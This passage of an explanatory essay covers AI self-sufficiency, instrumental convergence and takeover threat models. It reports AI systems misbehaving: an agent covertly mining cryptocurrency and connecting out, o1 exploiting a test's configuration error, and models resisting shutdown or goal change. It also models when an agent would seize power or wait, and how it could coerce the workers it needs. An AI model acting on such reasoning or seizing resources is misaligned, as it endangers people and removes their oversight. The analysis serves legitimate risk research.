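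The team applied this method to three estimates of what the factory would contain.

| Assumed composition | Elements needed | Soil for complete closure (kg per kg of machinery) |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own design | 18 | 45 |
| Simplified US consumption of materials | 28 | 1,631 |
| Detailed US consumption of materials | 84 | 2,984 |

In each case the factory could get more than 90 per cent of its materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to import the rest, and that a factory that had to be completely independent should use as few rare elements as possible.

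Closure by mass can overstate an AI system's independence. A factory that made 99 per cent of its own mass but imported its chips could not make a new computer without those imports. Information closure is just as important. The team considered letting people on Earth control the factory remotely. Such a factory could make all its own parts and still depend on the people controlling it.

Later designs start with less and become independent gradually. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Bootstrapping Space Industry* that as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, could start an industry that eventually sustained itself. People would control the first machines remotely, and the industry would become fully autonomous later.

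Closure is easier on Earth in one respect, because the world economy already makes every machine it uses. An AI population would mainly have to replace the people who operate and connect those machines, rather than fit a whole industry into 100 tons. Robots have long been taking over parts of this work. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese factory, announced by Fujitsu Fanuc, in which robots would make other robots. It would start with 100 supervisory staff and eventually need 200, less than a tenth as many as an ordinary factory with the same output. Fanuc's robots have been building robots for more than 40 years, but the company still employs thousands of people.

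### Robots that build robots

Once machines can do all the work of making more machines, their number can grow exponentially. In the simplest version of the lunar plan, the first year is spent setting up, and then each factory builds one copy of itself a year, which gives 512 factories after ten working years in total. If all the factories worked together on each new copy, there would be about 12,000 by then.

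Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. They expect three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, robots then replace those workers, and nanotechnology eventually replaces the robots. They estimate that in the second stage, robots and the factories that make them could double about once a year with existing physical technology, and faster as the technology improved.

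Binder reaches a similar figure from US government tables that record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He replaces workers with robots and chips and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction times. If robots and chips cost ten times as much, the doubling time would change little, because they are a small part of total output.

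Such growth would be much faster than today's mainly because the economy could reinvest far more of its output. People now consume about four fifths of that output, and doubling the number of factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. A robot that cost $30,000 and did the work of a $30-an-hour employee day and night would pay for itself in about six weeks, so there would be strong reasons to keep building.

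Growth would begin more slowly, since the economy has few autonomous robots and a limited supply of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. This transition is faster than Denain and Rivière expect, partly because Binder assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work.

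Binder's method captures how much industries depend on one another, which simpler models of growth leave out. But it uses industry-wide averages, which can hide a shortage of one machine or material. The tables would show what chip makers spend on equipment, but not that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines they need. Its customers cannot get twice as many machines next year just by paying twice as much.

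Binder also answers the objection that some jobs may be impossible to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. He thinks AI would probably have learned to do the remaining tasks by then. This is a good answer about growth, although people would have to learn the right skills and move to the right places. But the AI systems would still not be self-sufficient, because even an economy 20 times the size of today's would stop if people did one essential task in 20 and they all died.

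### Biological and nanotechnological shortcuts

Cotra and Lee discuss a second route to self-sufficient AI that might not need hundreds of millions of ordinary robots. Very capable AI systems would direct people and robots in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra thinks it is hard to be confident that this is very unlikely. In her account, AI systems might eventually run inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

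Bacteria show that a very small system can have almost complete closure. An *E. coli* cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, yet it can make all of its own parts from sugar, water and simple salts. It can divide in as little as 20 minutes when food is plentiful. Even doubling once an hour, a single cell would become a tonne of bacteria after 60 doublings, or two and a half days, though the bacteria would run out of food long before that.

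*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists reasons some writers on AI risk expect an AI to prefer nanotechnology. Microscopic machines could multiply quickly and be hard to detect, would not depend on a power grid, and might provide better computers than chips. The essay suggests that ordinary robots could also make an AI independent of people, but would need an industry comparable to the whole world economy, with chip factories as the main difficulty.

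A comment on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests breeding a large mass of small fly-like creatures and merging them into bigger biological robots, which could then build ordinary mines and factories. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days. Metamorphosis rearranges the material of a larva into a very different body, but nobody knows how to design an animal that turns into a mining robot. Flies do not need a worldwide supply chain, but they do need food that already contains complex molecules, including vitamins they cannot make, and somebody would have to grow that food in enormous quantities.

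The more ambitious proposals go back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued in the 1980s that machines could build objects by placing molecules precisely. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that a machine's "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so there would be no room for enough of them to control every atom in a reaction. He added that the atoms would tend to stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that his machines would not need such fingers, and that enzymes, and the ribosomes that assemble proteins in cells, already control chemical reactions precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where many machine materials, such as steel and crystalline silicon, cannot be made.

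A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what reactions such systems could perform, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make. The physicist Richard Jones has argued that random thermal motion and sticky surfaces would stop tiny versions of ordinary gears and levers from working, and that workable designs would have to look more like the soft, wet machinery of cells. These doubts are most serious for Drexler's hard, dry machines and much weaker for engineered cells, which could use the same effects that living cells do.

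A disadvantage of cells is that they mostly make more cells. Bacteria already produce drugs and fuels for people, but no known organism can make an advanced chip, and nobody has shown how living tissue could run a large language model. Until someone does, an AI that replaced human labour with biological machines would still have to operate chip factories or find a new kind of computer. Lee thinks that a large enough number of intelligent AI systems would probably find a way eventually, but that it might take them decades. He compares the problem to building an artificial bird. Engineers can make aircraft that fly far faster than any bird, but they are nowhere near making one that flies as efficiently and can land on a branch.

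## Why needs could lead an agent to seek resources

An agent that needs chips and electricity has a reason to acquire them, whether or not anybody tells it to. Acquiring them would be an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps achieve its other goals, much as most people seek money. Many writers on AI risk expect capable agents to share this goal even if they have little else in common. This could bring the agents into conflict with people who need the same land, energy and materials.

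### Why almost any goal could use more

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies, which he calls drives.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is off, so it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It would also break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources to further that goal. Omohundro names space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) as the basic resources, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

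The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by combining two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. If both are true, people could predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing what it ultimately wants. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Few people have an urge to file a tax return, but they do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with most of their other plans.

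An agent that needs a resource won't always try to acquire more of it. Omohundro also expects advanced systems to use resources efficiently, and an agent with a fixed amount of work might meet its needs entirely by using less. But the production formula given earlier implies that extra materials become more valuable as an agent's thinking improves, so a capable agent with plenty left to do would have a stronger reason to acquire them than a less capable one.

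### What the formal models prove

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe divided into regions. An agent has a pool of resources, and the resources it spends in a region determine what it can do there. Some actions also produce resources that it can use elsewhere. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total.

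Suppose the agent can collect resources from a region at no lasting cost, just as a solar panel eventually returns the energy that went into making it. Let G be how much better the agent could do elsewhere with those resources, and let D be the most that the state of the region itself could matter to it. Every optimal plan then takes resources from the region if

G > D

If an agent does not care about the region, D is zero, so any gain from taking resources there is enough. An agent that cares a little may still take them. For example, if the difference between the best and worst states of a forest is worth 5 units to the agent, and timber from the forest would gain it 8 units elsewhere, every optimal plan takes some timber.

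The theorem does not specify how much the agent takes, but a toy example illustrates an extreme case. Each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a cell to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the other regions contain enough 0s, every optimal plan destroys all the cells, or all but one, in a region the agent does not care about. In a region it does care about, the agent turns the 0s into 1s or destroys them for energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that people would be at risk in either kind of region, since their preferences are unlikely to match the agent's.

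These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent finds the best possible plan, which requires it to be more or less omniscient. It values only the final state, so it doesn't count effort or delay in themselves against a plan. It also exists outside the universe it acts on, so threats to it are awkward to model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge all this except the point about delay, and say that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

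The model is still useful for showing what a critic has to deny. In it, the Earth is safe from an indifferent agent only if collecting the Earth's resources would use up more than it yields. Abundant resources elsewhere are not enough, although the physicist Frank Tipler has claimed that they would lead powerful agents to leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a net loss is unlikely, because each square metre of land receives around 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds around 10^8 joules in living matter. With that much sunlight, roughly 50 square metres of ordinary solar panels could run one of the 1-kilowatt agents assumed earlier. The living matter contains only about ten days' worth of sunlight, so the agent would have much more reason to want the land than the plants and animals on it.

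#### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what an agent would do under most possible goals. Their general result can be seen in a small decision tree:

```
start ---- switch off ---- outcome A
      \
       \-- stay on ------- outcome B
                   \------ outcome C
```

Suppose an agent gets outcome A if it switches itself off, but can later choose between B and C if it stays on. Suppose also that its goal is equally likely to rank the three outcomes in any order. A ranks first for a third of goals, so staying on is the best choice for the other two thirds. If staying on led to nine outcomes instead of two, it would be best for nine tenths of goals.

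Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent can do from a given position, averaged over many goals. If the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for an agent that has switched off, 2/3 for one that can choose the better of two outcomes, and n/(n + 1) for one that can choose the best of n. The average rises quickly at first, but going from ten options to eleven adds less than 0.01. If extra options took resources to obtain, an agent would therefore soon find that most of them were not worth obtaining.

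The paper proves that similar results apply to many larger environments, including many where someone can shut down or destroy the agent. In the simplest case, one branch contains a copy of everything another branch offers, plus more, so more goals favour the larger branch than the smaller one.

The bias disappears if the agent cares only about the next step, since it then has no use for later options. Some goals, such as being off, also favour the smaller branch. More importantly, the proof counts possible goals and assumes that the agent pursues them perfectly. Developers don't pick goals at random, and training produces imperfect agents. Turner and colleagues leave extending the theory to systems that learn for later work.

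### Whether a useful thing is worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes the main challenge to these arguments, which is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he doesn't plan to become one because he values his time more and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, because that would only delay the milk.

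Gallow tests the convergence thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the decision tree, because staying on leads to a further choice, where Sia can pick whichever later outcome it likes best.

Gallow finds three biases. One is that, with three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, so it is rarely extreme. Under Gallow's assumptions, the spread of an act's possible values is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for an even gamble over four outcomes. The certain outcome is therefore more likely to be either the best option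 or the worst. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources usually leaves less to chance, and inventing new technology may well leave more to chance.

Sia also tends to keep its existing desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to choose acts that allow more choices later. But those acts don't necessarily give Sia more resources or even keep it alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Playing can lead to many more choices, so with most randomly chosen desires Sia would play, despite the one in six chance of death.

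The models also differ in what an agent can care about. Turner and colleagues, like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, often ignore the possibility that an agent cares how it reaches an outcome. Gallow's Sia may prefer calculating the digits of π to stopping to collect materials. If agents can have preferences like this, gathering resources may have a downside for them.

Gallow's argument is a strong objection to inferring that agents will pursue whatever would be useful. It is less informative about the systems people will build, because nobody intends to build an AI with random desires. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument and says that an AI trained for a task might well want to do that task. But wanting to do the task could make resource seeking either more or less likely. Developers want AI to cure diseases and run companies, and both take far more resources than fetching milk.

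Other philosophers also find the thesis weaker than it first appears. Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that it contains some truth but may not predict much. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but do not always destroy their rivals, partly because they may care at least modestly about their rivals' people. An AI might likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction.

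### Whether demand would ever stop

An agent with a reason to acquire some resources might still stop at a modest amount. Yudkowsky argues against relying on this in the MIRI post that compares sparing the Earth's sunlight to giving away $77 out of $170 billion. His figure for the Earth's share of the light comes from simple geometry. The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, and at its distance d from the Sun the light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The share of sunlight that the Earth receives is therefore

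r² / (4d²) = (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could keep people alive with an even smaller share of its energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing their food would take much more.

Yudkowsky expects that an AI that did not care about the Earth would not leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach it, because the AI would do slightly better without the gap. An agent might have other reasons to spare people, such as depending on them. However, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would almost always have better options.

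This refutes the claim that the Earth is safe just because the solar system is large. But very little concern for people might be enough to protect it. By the inequality above, if energy's value to the agent were proportional to its amount, the agent would leave the gap as long as it valued doing so at more than 4.5 ten-billionths of the value of all its energy. Yudkowsky doubts that developers could give an AI even that much concern for people. The toy example suggests another problem, which is that an agent that cares about a place may want to rearrange it.

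#### Goals that an agent can satisfy

An agent could keep using resources even when its goal seems to need only a limited amount of them. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count again and again. Each check would be less valuable than the last, but the agent would never stop if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

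This changes if each check uses even a tiny amount of resources. Suppose the agent begins with a 1 per cent chance of having made a mistake, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining risk. If a check uses resources worth a millionth of the value of success, the first four checks are worthwhile and the fifth is not. The example shows that a limited goal does not guarantee limited demand, but it does not show that demand would be unlimited in practice.

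A designer could also tell an agent to accept any result that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Yudkowsky replies that building a second AI that never stops could also be good enough, and might even take the least effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same objection. The objection shows that a satisficing agent could choose a dangerous plan, but not that it would choose one when simpler plans are available.

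Yudkowsky gives a more practical reason to expect some AI systems to want more resources. If an AI escaped to the woods, ran on a 1-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Developers earn more from systems that work tirelessly on hard problems, and a single insatiable system would be enough to use up the sunlight.

Grace thinks the commercial incentives are more mixed. If systems that maximise a goal tend to cause harm, they will also cause smaller problems for their users, who may prefer something less single-minded. Employers often prefer staff who reliably follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unexpected ways. Grace describes AI systems that behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, who makes sensible plans and forecasts but does not look for every possible way to increase profits. Such systems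 could be very useful without seeking unlimited resources. Her argument is reasonable for harms that fall on users, but companies have much less reason to avoid harms that fall on everyone else.

#### Short time horizons

Resources are also less useful to an agent that cares only about the near future. Grace observes that someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game should not spend the game gathering resources to invest in better chess. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI systems that do.

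A preference for earlier results limits an agent's resource seeking less reliably than a deadline does. A chess program with five minutes left gains nothing from a factory that takes a year to build. An agent without a deadline, however, might be able to build robot factories that double in number every year. If it values a factory next year at 80 per cent of one today, two factories next year are worth 1.6 today, so it gives up one now to get them. If it values next year's factory at only 40 per cent, the two are worth 0.8, so it does not. Bostrom notes that discounting applies to future costs as well as future benefits. An agent that finds expansion worthwhile now may therefore find it equally worthwhile in a million years, even if it now cares very little about what happens then.

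Short tasks can add up to long projects. If a company uses an agent to run a laboratory for ten years, the agent may need to plan years ahead for equipment and electricity, even if each experiment lasts only a week.

#### The cost of acquiring more

Grace grants that almost any goal gives an agent some interest in controlling the universe, but points out that taking control would be extremely difficult and resource-intensive. She would like some good romance, for example, but trying to take over the universe is not the best way to find it. A takeover would probably be easier for an AI than for her, but the basic argument does not establish whether it would be easy enough to be the best plan for most goals, which is a quantitative question.

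Greater capability can reduce the energy, time and risk of failure involved in acquiring resources. An agent that had to fight for a power station might give up on the plan, while a more capable one with the same goal might buy the station or build its own. Gallow objects to the claim that a superintelligence could acquire resources at almost no cost. He argues that a cost is something an agent does not want, so the claim assumes knowledge of the agent's desires. He is right about costs such as an interruption to favourite work, but energy, time and risk of failure matter to many different goals.

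### Resource seeking in real systems

Evidence from real systems is easier to interpret if one separates seeking resources for a task from seeking them in general. An agent that requests more memory because its program keeps crashing is seeking resources for a task, and should stop once the program works. An agent that accumulates memory it has no use for yet, or keeps it after finishing, is seeking resources in general. That is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but seeking resources for a task can also do harm if the task is large or the agent ignores limits on what it may use.

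The best-known case involves ROME, a coding agent trained by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the team's report, *Let It Flow* (2025), a firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a configuration error, then traced the traffic to the agent's actions during training. They found that the agent had made an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked for either action, and the team described them as side effects of training a tool-using agent by rewarding success.

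The incident is good evidence that agents can misuse the computers they run on, but much weaker evidence that they do so for the reasons Omohundro gave. Mining cryptocurrency looks like resource seeking, since money is useful for most goals, but nothing in the report indicates that the agent had a use for the money. Mining also took computing power away from the agent's own training, which is odd if it was trying to become more capable. Programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency are a common form of malware, so the model may have reproduced a pattern from its training data without any plan. The only account of the incident comes from the developers.

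In other incidents, agents more clearly sought resources for a particular task. Yudkowsky discusses a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found that a configuration error gave it access to the system running the test, which it used to start the program and obtain the answer. It gained more control than the testers had intended, but used it only to finish the exercise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also seem to have been pursuing a task, since METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Yudkowsky thinks o1's persistence resulted naturally from training on difficult problems. If he is right, agents could seek resources for tasks more often as tasks get harder, even if they never develop a general tendency to seek them.

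In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents in a simulated world where they needed energy to survive and could gather it, share it or attack one another. When energy was plentiful, agents often shared it. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked others in more than 80 per cent of cases. Compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent when the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal area. However, models have read many stories and games about fighting over scarce supplies, and may have been imitating them.

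Instructions can change such results. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested a model for behaviour such as avoiding shutdown and copying itself. The model showed this behaviour in about 82 per cent of cases when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and in about 3 per cent when the addition discouraged it. This is encouraging for developers who want to prevent resource seeking, but it also means that a high test score may reflect the prompt more than any stable goal of the model.

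A better test would give an agent a task that needs a known amount of computation and offer it extra computation at different prices. An agent that sought computation only for the task would buy roughly what it needed and return any left over. If it kept buying as the price fell, and kept the surplus after finishing, that would be much stronger evidence of a general demand for resources. The price at which it stopped buying would also show how expensive computation must be to limit that demand.

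## How dependence on people could restrain an agent

An agent that would gain by taking people's land or power stations might still not take them, because it needs people's help or because people could fight back. People could lose one of these protections and keep the other.

### Hume on justice and power

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume argues that rules of justice, such as respect for property, exist because they are useful. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother to divide it up. After a shipwreck, survivors may take whatever keeps them alive. The rules are useful in ordinary life, where goods are limited and people are only moderately generous.

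Hume then imagines rational creatures who live among people but are so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never make people feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks people ought to treat them gently, but that they would have no rights or property and would have to hand over whatever people wanted. *Hume on Resentment*, a commentary on the passage, points out that they could obey orders and resent their low status, yet would have no part in the conventions that create rights.

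Today's AI systems are in roughly this position, since a company can delete a model without fear of reprisal. If AI became far more powerful than people, the positions would be reversed, and people's safety would depend on whatever concern the AI had for them.

Dependence protects people only if they can withhold what the other side needs. Hume's test is whether the weaker side can resist, and a group can be needed and still fail it. He says that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, although those nations could not have lasted a generation without women. Plantation owners also depended completely on the people they enslaved.

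Hume also describes beings who could each survive and reproduce without help. He argues that they would have no use for justice, because restraint would gain them nothing. A self-sufficient AI population, in Cotra's sense, would be in much the same position towards humanity, though its members might still need rules among themselves. Many philosophers reject Hume's view that the powerless have no claims of justice. Even if they are correct, Hume may still be right about how the powerful tend to behave.

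### The self-destruction argument

AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone before it could sustain itself would also destroy itself, because its data centres would soon fail without the people who run and supply them. The argument is a response to Yudkowsky's warning that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could mean everyone on Earth dying in the same second.

The post answers four objections. An AI might work out how to do all of these jobs itself, but without practice it could not be sure of its skills and would be risking its future by relying on them. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could force or persuade skilled people to work for it, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people all over the world. It might not care whether it survived, but an AI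 without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone.

The reply about practice is the weakest, because people have commercial incentives to automate chip production and may openly give AI systems the practice and pay for the equipment.

More broadly, one commenter thought the post overstated the AI's difficulties and missed obvious partial solutions because it was written without imagining being an AI that wanted to solve them. Readers on the forum LessWrong discussing *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) suggested several such solutions. The AI might control a fraction of today's workers with implants, find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or start with enough automated industry to keep it going for years while it learned to repair the rest.

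None of these has to solve the whole problem, because each could give the AI time to work on the others. The public grid would fail much sooner than most chips, so an AI planning to survive without people would need its own power supply long before it needed a chip factory.

The reader who proposed these solutions still expects that an AI could become self-sufficient most quickly and with the fewest resources by keeping some people alive, possibly for generations. This supports AI Impacts' conclusion that a sudden attack on everyone would be a mistake for most AI systems, but it gives little reason to think an AI would spare the people it did not need.

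### Controlling the people an agent needs

An agent that relies on people could still control them. Planned Obsolescence notes that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret, into building what the systems lack. They would also not need everyone. A workforce of 50 million, towards the upper end of Cotra's guess of tens of millions, would be less than 1 per cent of humanity, although more people would be needed to feed and look after those workers.

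Workers could refuse to cooperate, but they would have to organise while an AI might read their messages, bribe some of them and threaten the rest. Their strongest option would be to shut down the grid that powers data centres. But the same grid also pumps drinking water and keeps hospitals running, so people could not shut it down for long without great suffering. The threat would be more credible if they could cut off data centres separately.

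*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence would not need to keep people for their different points of view, because it could design a range of AI minds that differed from one another more than humans do and used less energy. It adds that doctors who use AI often diagnose less accurately than the AI alone. This example concerns a narrow task and does not show that human advice is useless in general, but it does suggest that people cannot rely on remaining useful as advisers.

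Dependence also does not restrain an agent that fails to think ahead. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion compares this danger to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. An AI imitating the villains in its training data might seize computers and power supplies without considering what would happen next. It would later need maintenance and find no engineers available. An agent with a deadline could be just as dangerous without making any mistake, because a chip shortage in three years would not affect a job it has to finish by Friday.

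### Acting now or waiting

Dependence on people gives an agent that plans ahead a reason to delay a takeover. The takeover would fail if the agent then lost its power supply, so its chance of success is low while the agent needs people and rises as the agent learns to manage without them.

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how strong this reason is. Suppose an agent compares only its chances of success. If it has a 5 per cent chance now and would have a 40 per cent chance in three years, it waits. But if it expects its developer to replace it soon, its chance of success after waiting might be only 3 per cent, and it does better to act now. In general, it waits if

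s × q > p

Here p is the agent's chance of success now, q is its chance later if it is still running with the same goals, and s is the probability that it will be. If the agent has an even chance of being replaced each year, it has a one in eight chance of lasting three years. Waiting three years then gives it a 5 per cent chance of success overall, the same as acting now, and any higher risk of replacement favours acting at once.

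That risk may be high. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a company will replace even a moderately misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals people do not want), since a system whose goals overlap 40 per cent with the company's is worth much less than one whose goals overlap 80 per cent. They also cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, although such behaviour, like resource seeking, can depend heavily on the prompt. An agent that expected its successor to share its goals would have no reason to hurry.

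The formula also shows how trying to preserve human leverage could backfire. Yamakawa suggests that people might deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep bargaining with it, but warns that this could entrench conflict with systems that want to survive. If a delay reduced the agent's later chance from 40 to 4 per cent but left its present chance at 5 per cent, an agent that would have waited would instead have reason to act immediately. A delay that also reduced the present chance, for example by keeping robots out of power stations, would be safer.

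The discussion so far has assumed that the agent has no alternative to a takeover. Suppose instead that living peacefully with people is worth a tenth as much to it as a successful takeover, and that a failed takeover is worth nothing. The agent would then reject a 5 per cent chance of success, even if it never expected a better one. But it would still accept a 40 per cent chance, so to keep restraining it, the benefits of peace would have to grow with its power.

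### Legal rights as an incentive

Salib and Goldstein propose making peace more attractive by giving AI systems some legal rights. Under present law, a company owns its AI and may modify or delete it, and the state would help the company if the AI resisted. The AI would therefore have reason to fear everyone who might side with the company, possibly all of humanity. They model this as a game between "humans" and "AIs", each treated as a single player.

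| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment makes no difference, because they already expect people to shut them down.

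#### Why protection from deletion might not be enough

The most obvious reform would be to forbid companies from deleting AI systems. In the model, owners could still make an AI work almost entirely for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. If obedience then gave the AIs a payoff of 1,500 and humans 3,500, the AIs would obey and neither side would attack.

This peace is fragile. AIs must get more than 1,000 for obeying, or they will rebel, and humans must keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AIs alone, which invites an attack. Both conditions can be met if the two shares total 5,000, but not if they total 3,999, as they do when attacks are somewhat more costly. Humans could also break their promise later, since whatever the AIs gain from such protection, humans lose.

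#### What contracts would add

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court could easily enforce that contract, but it couldn't enforce a contract not to attack, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

In the paper's example of a single sale, each side gets 1 if there is no exchange and 3 if the seller delivers and the buyer pays. Without enforcement, a buyer who takes the goods and keeps the money gets 5, so sensible sellers refuse to deal. With enforcement, damages and legal costs leave a cheat with only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

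An attack ends all future trade. By these figures, each contract gains each side 2 units, while attacking a peaceful opponent gains the attacker an extra 2,000. Trade therefore outweighs an attack only after more than 1,000 contracts, or just over ten years at 100 contracts a year. An agent with a 50% chance of being replaced each year could expect only about 400 units from all its future contracts, so the right to trade would do little to restrain it unless it also expected to survive.

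Even with extensive trade, the best reply to an opponent who is about to attack is still to attack, because a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Trade can keep the peace between sides that already expect peace, but it does not guarantee that they will expect it. Salib and Goldstein point out that countries that trade heavily with each other are less likely to go to war. This gives some support to the proposal, though Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

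#### Objections

The proposal is meant for AI systems in a wide range around human ability. Salib and Goldstein accept that a much more powerful system might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for longer than many assume. In Restrepo's model, however, the AI's gain from trading with people disappears as computation becomes abundant, so legal rights would do the least to restrain AI when it was most dangerous.

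Contracts could also help an AI to outgrow its need for people. It could legally use its earnings to buy robots, power stations and shares in a chip factory. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so the law could impose duties on it and punish it for fraud, violence or building up too much power. This is a reasonable answer while courts can still seize the property. It would fail once the AI could defend its power stations by force, because Hume's condition would then apply again, with people as the side that cannot resist.

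As the paper acknowledges, the model's predictions also depend on its payoffs. They depend on treating humanity as one player too, but in practice an AI company would bear much of the cost of letting its AI work for itself, while everyone would share the benefit of peace. Companies would therefore have reason to oppose such a law even if it made the world safer.

### When institutions need people less

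Governments and companies depend on people too, and AI could reduce that dependence even if no AI system tried to seize anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought to function. They think the importance of labour is easy to underestimate because no society has ever done without human labour.

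In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Companies therefore mostly use people's work to make things that people want. If AI did the work, people would have less income unless governments redistributed it, and companies would have less reason to produce for them. People might still live comfortably on a shrinking share of a growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a worse case, in which competition with AI for land and energy would leave many people unable to afford necessities.

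#### Rulers and the ruled

States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues attribute mass education and wider political rights partly to this need, and cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that became democracies after investing in their people. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police sometimes refuse. An automated security force would refuse only if its designers had built it to, and it could detect protests before they began.

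People could lose leverage over a government as automated companies provide more of its revenue. As a rough example, suppose a general strike halves the taxes a government collects from workers. If those taxes make up 80 per cent of its revenue, the strike cuts revenue by 40 per cent and the government has to negotiate. If they make up 10 per cent and the rest comes from automated companies, the strike cuts revenue by 5 per cent and the government can probably wait for it to end.

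The closest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and tend to be less responsive to everyone else. In a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that if states and companies earn their income from AI, they will lose the incentive to invest in ordinary people, as some oil-rich states have. They call this danger the "intelligence curse". They recommend spreading AI's capabilities widely, so that people remain economically valuable, and strengthening democratic institutions in advance.

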